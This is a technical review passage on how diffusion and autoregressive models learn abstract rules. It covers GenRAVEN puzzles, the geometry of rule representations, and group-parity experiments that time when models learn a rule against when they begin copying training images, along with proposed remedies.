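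Autoregressive models don't have to use a fixed order either. In *Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) adapted them to generate groups of tokens in any order, and the adapted models beat diffusion models at answering questions and filling gaps in stories. But diffusion may have an advantage when training data is repeated. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared 100 models of each kind and attributed diffusion's better generalization to its exposure to many token orders. Both results are for language.

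In GenRAVEN the missing panel is always the last one, so GPT2 reads all eight known panels before generating it. If the first panel were missing, GPT2 would have to generate it before reading any of the others, while the Twisted Diffusion Sampler could run on DiT-S as before. GPT2's advantage has therefore been shown only for the last panel, and moving the missing panel would be a simple way to test whether it holds for other positions.

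## How rules are represented and when copying begins: work of 2025 and 2026

In both GenRAVEN papers, Wang and colleagues scored the puzzles their models produced and reported no probing of hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The evidence below on how networks represent rules and when they begin to copy comes from other models.

### Rules as clouds of points

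Shang and colleagues trained four image classifiers to identify the rule in a row of three panels. They trained them on 35 of the 40 rules in SimplifiedRPM and tested them on the other five. Each test had a sample row and two candidate rows, one of which followed the sample's rule. The network's answer was the candidate whose internal representation was closer to the sample's.

A representation is a list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions, so all the rows that follow one rule form a cloud. The network makes an error when a point from the wrong cloud lies closer to the sample than a point from the right one. Shang and colleagues predict how often this happens from a signal-to-noise ratio:

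SNR = (signal + size difference) / √(1/D + overlap)

The signal is the squared distance between the centers of the two clouds, relative to their size. D is the dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads. A higher D helps because distances within the cloud then vary less. Overlap measures how far the clouds spread toward each other. A ratio of 1 predicts an error rate of 16%, and a ratio of 2 predicts 2%. The predicted error rates closely matched those measured on unseen rules in all four networks.

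Signal trades off against dimensionality. The 35 trained rules occupy about 35 dimensions, and training also compresses the unseen rules into that space. This moves the clouds apart but reduces their dimensionality, so an unseen rule has to be distinguished along directions that the trained rules already use.

On the same kind of test, 25 people had an average error of 0.270, and SCL, the best of the four networks, had 0.268. People took longer on the pairs of rules that were harder for SCL. The closeness of the averages is partly coincidental, because SCL had trained on 35 related rules and the people had no training. All four networks also learned from rule labels, which the GenRAVEN models never received, so the GenRAVEN models may not have the same geometry.

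Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced how a diffusion transformer handles spatial relations when it draws two objects from a description such as "red square above blue circle". When each word had a fixed random vector, one attention head marked where an object should go and another supplied its shape. Cutting the first head's link to the relation words lowered accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%. With the pretrained text encoder T5, the model took the relation mainly from the word for the second shape, and inserting "the" before the second object lowered accuracy from 81% to 50%.

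### Group parity

To measure when a model learns a rule and when it starts copying, experimenters need a rule whose difficulty they can adjust. Wang, Finn and Liu chose group parity for their 2025 workshop paper, *When rule learning breaks*. They extended the study in May 2026 in *The two clocks and the innovation window*.

Each sample is a 6×6 image of 36 bits, split into groups of G bits, and every group must contain an even number of "on" bits. With G = 3, there are 12 groups, and each must have either zero or two bits on. Half of the possible patterns for a group are valid, so a random image has a 1 in 4,096 chance of satisfying the rule in all 12. That still leaves about 16.8 million valid images, and a training set of 4,096 covers very few of them.

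Under a parity rule, flipping any bit makes a valid group invalid, and seeing all but one of the bits gives no information about whether the group is valid. Raising G therefore makes the rule harder while the image stays the same size.

The main diffusion model, DiT-mini, has six layers and trained for a million steps on 256 images per step. Wang and colleagues define the rule-learning time as the first step at which more than 90% of samples reliably obey the rule, and the memorization time as the first step at which more than 10% reliably match a training image.

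### The two times

DiT-mini took about 1,000 steps to learn the rule at G = 2, 10,000 at G = 3 and 100,000 at G = 4, a tenfold rise for each extra bit. Enlarging the training set from 1,024 images to 65,536 made almost no difference to this time at G = 2 and G = 3.

The memorization time behaved the other way round. It was similar for every G, including rules that the model never learned, but it rose with the number of training images, N:

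DiT-mini: memorization time ≈ 35 × N^1.14 steps

GPT-mini: memorization time ≈ 2.1 × N^0.97 steps

For N = 4,096, the first formula gives 35 × 13,100, or roughly 460,000 steps, and the second gives 2.1 × 3,190, or roughly 6,700. Both exponents are close to 1, so doubling the training set roughly doubles the memorization time, which means memorization depends mainly on how often the model has seen each image.

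Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-mini starts copying sooner than DiT-mini because it receives the same opening bits each time an image is repeated, whereas DiT-mini receives the image with new noise. GPT-mini also learned the rules sooner, and the gap between learning them and starting to copy was shorter than in DiT-mini.

The numbers 35 and 2.1 apply to this setup. In tests on 6×6 Latin squares and Sudoku grids, Wang and colleagues represented each symbol as either one number or six. With six, most models never reached the memorization threshold during the training run. They think this is because the training grids are then farther apart, so a model has to distort more of the space between them before it starts producing copies.

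### The innovation window

The innovation window is the period between the two times, when most samples are valid and few are copies. For DiT-mini with 4,096 images, it runs from about 1,000 to 460,000 steps at G = 2, and from about 100,000 to 460,000 steps at G = 4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on harder rules to timing. As G increases, models take longer to learn the rule, but the time they take to memorize training examples stays the same, so at large enough G they start copying before they learn the rule. At G = 9 and above, no model learned the rule within a million steps, not even one with 12 layers. Any gains in validity those models made late in training came from copies.

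More data should delay copying and so give the model time to learn the rule first. The results at G = 6 partly support this. DiT-mini failed with 1,024 or 2,048 images, where copying came first, and could learn the rule with 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384, though one of the three runs with 4,096 images began copying instead.

Two other results fit the race less well. Successful runs at G = 6 learned the rule in about 100,000 steps, much the same as at G = 4, whereas a tenfold rise per bit would put the time near 10 million. The steep early trend evidently doesn't continue, so we can't extend it to find where the window closes. With 65,536 images, only one of three runs learned G = 6. Copying can't have stopped the other two, because the formula puts it at about 11 million steps, long after training ended. Near the limit of what the model can learn, success seems to depend partly on chance.

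A larger model doesn't necessarily have a longer window between learning the rule and starting to copy, because it does both sooner. The smallest diffusion model copied almost nothing in a million steps.

In these experiments, a training set of 4,096 images contains essentially every valid group when G is at most 12, so a new valid image can only be a new combination of familiar groups. At G = 3, a model could therefore pass by learning a list of four valid patterns. At larger G, many valid groups are missing from the training set, and the groups that the models didn't copy were valid about half the time, which is chance. The 2024 result for DiT-S is stronger evidence of rule learning in this respect, because most of its rows were valid and none were copies.

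Exact matching also makes the end of the window look more abrupt than it is. Well before copying began, the valid new images were already differing from their nearest training image in fewer and fewer bits. *When rule learning breaks* recommends early stopping to keep a model that has learned the rule from starting to copy. This trend suggests stopping soon after the rule appears, because samples from late in the window, though new, are close to training images.

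### Regions of attraction and the split in the loss

The denoising field consists of arrows, each pointing from a noisy array to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. An image's region of attraction is the set of points from which following the arrows leads to that image.

Wang and colleagues examined these regions in a DiT-mini run with G = 3 and 4,096 images. They took a training image and flipped two bits in one group, which gave a valid image from outside the training set. Flipping each bit alone gave two more images, both invalid. They then plotted the field across the square with these four images as its corners.

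At step 14,000, before the model had learned the rule, all four corners had regions of similar size. By step 119,000, the regions of the two valid images had expanded into those of the invalid ones, and the training image had no advantage over the new one. By step 492,000, the training image's region had spread into that of the valid new image, so a noisy array closer to the new image could end up as a copy of the training image.

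The loss changed in the same order. Wang and colleagues compared the denoising error on training images, held-out valid images, and random bits. Around the rule-learning time, the error on random bits separated from the other two. Around the memorization time, the error on training images fell below the error on held-out valid images. Both separations came somewhat before the corresponding changes in the samples, so the loss could give early warning of copying.

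The split between training and unseen images appeared only at moderate noise, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 2. For scale, the values for on and off are 2 apart, and the nearest valid images are usually about 2.8 apart. With very little noise the original image is obvious, and with a great deal almost any image could be the original, so it makes little difference at either extreme whether the model favors valid images in general or the ones it trained on.

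In GPT-mini, the split appeared at particular positions in the sequence. With G = 6, the first five bits of a group can take any values, but they determine the sixth. As GPT-mini learned the rule, its loss on valid sequences first separated from its loss on random ones at this last bit of each group. When it began to memorize, its losses on training and unseen sequences separated at every position after about the 11th. This is roughly the expected point, because 12 freely chosen bits have 4,096 combinations, as many as there were training images, so the opening bits by then nearly identify a single image.

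These measurements show the noise level or position at which the change occurs, but not which layers or attention heads compute parity. The work on spatial relations did identify such components for its task.

### Products and sums

A rule that involves many bits can still be easy to learn. Wang and colleagues trained DiT-mini on a count rule, which requires exactly K of the 36 bits to be 1 and the rest to be -1. The model learned it in about 1,000 steps, as fast as parity with G = 2, and the choice of K hardly mattered.

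They explain the difference with an energy, a function that is lowest for valid images. At low noise, the denoiser has to approximate the slope of this function, which gives the direction in which to move each bit. If "on" is -1 and "off" is 1, a group with an even number of on bits has a product of 1. The two rules then correspond to these penalties:

parity, for each group: (x1 × x2 × ... × xG − 1)²

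count, for the whole image of D bits: (x1 + x2 + ... + xD − (2K − D))²

The count target is 2K − D because K bits contribute 1 each and the other D − K contribute −1 each. For D = 36 and K = 9, the target is −18. An image with ten 1s sums to −16, which is 2 too high, and the correction to every bit depends on that one number. Under parity, the correction to a bit depends on the product of all the other bits in its group, and flipping any one of them can reverse the correction.

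*When rule learning breaks* argues that an attention layer mainly combines tokens in pairs, so a product of many bits takes several layers to build. Depth helped in its experiments, where a 12-layer model learned G = 6 almost perfectly, while models with three and six layers managed only up to G = 4. But Wang and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that one layer is enough to express parity for a fixed G, so several layers can't be strictly necessary. A network could, for instance, count the on bits and check whether the count is even. At least part of the difficulty must therefore be in finding such a solution during training.

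Wang and colleagues suggest that the same difficulty may explain why diffusion models struggled with XOR in GenRAVEN. They haven't tested this, and two results fit it poorly. XOR on shape requires each shape to appear in none or exactly two of the three panels, which is parity with G = 3, and DiT-mini learned groups of that size without trouble. Diffusion models also did poorly on AND and OR, which aren't parity rules. All three rules require working out whether a shape appears anywhere among a panel's nine positions, and that may be the harder step.

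Other evidence suggests that high-order products are only part of the problem. Shang and colleagues' classifiers also had more trouble with logical rules than with any others they were trained on, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to diffusion. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* reports that diffusion models learned to put the sun and a shadow on opposite sides of an object. They did not learn the exact relation between the sun's height and the shadow's length, even though that relation involves very few quantities.

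### Proposed remedies

Larger datasets delayed copying in the parity experiments. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero during training, also helped GPT-mini. At G = 6, a fairly strong weight decay of 0.3 gave the longest gap between learning the rule and copying. In DiT-mini, weight decay had little effect on when the model memorized, and a strong value could prevent it from learning the rule.

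Shang and colleagues tested a different remedy, training their SCL classifier directly to increase the signal-to-noise ratio between rules. The clouds gained dimensions and overlapped less, but the error on unseen rules, 0.162, was statistically no different from the error after ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues propose three changes for harder parity rules, but haven't tried them. The first is to add layers that multiply values directly, or tokens or memory units that gather information from the whole image and send it back to every position. The second is to add a training task that requires the network to represent parity, such as predicting the parity of a partly hidden group. The third is to start with small groups and raise G gradually during training. If this third change worked at G = 9, the obstacle there would be the path that training takes rather than what the network can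 compute, because the architecture would be the same.
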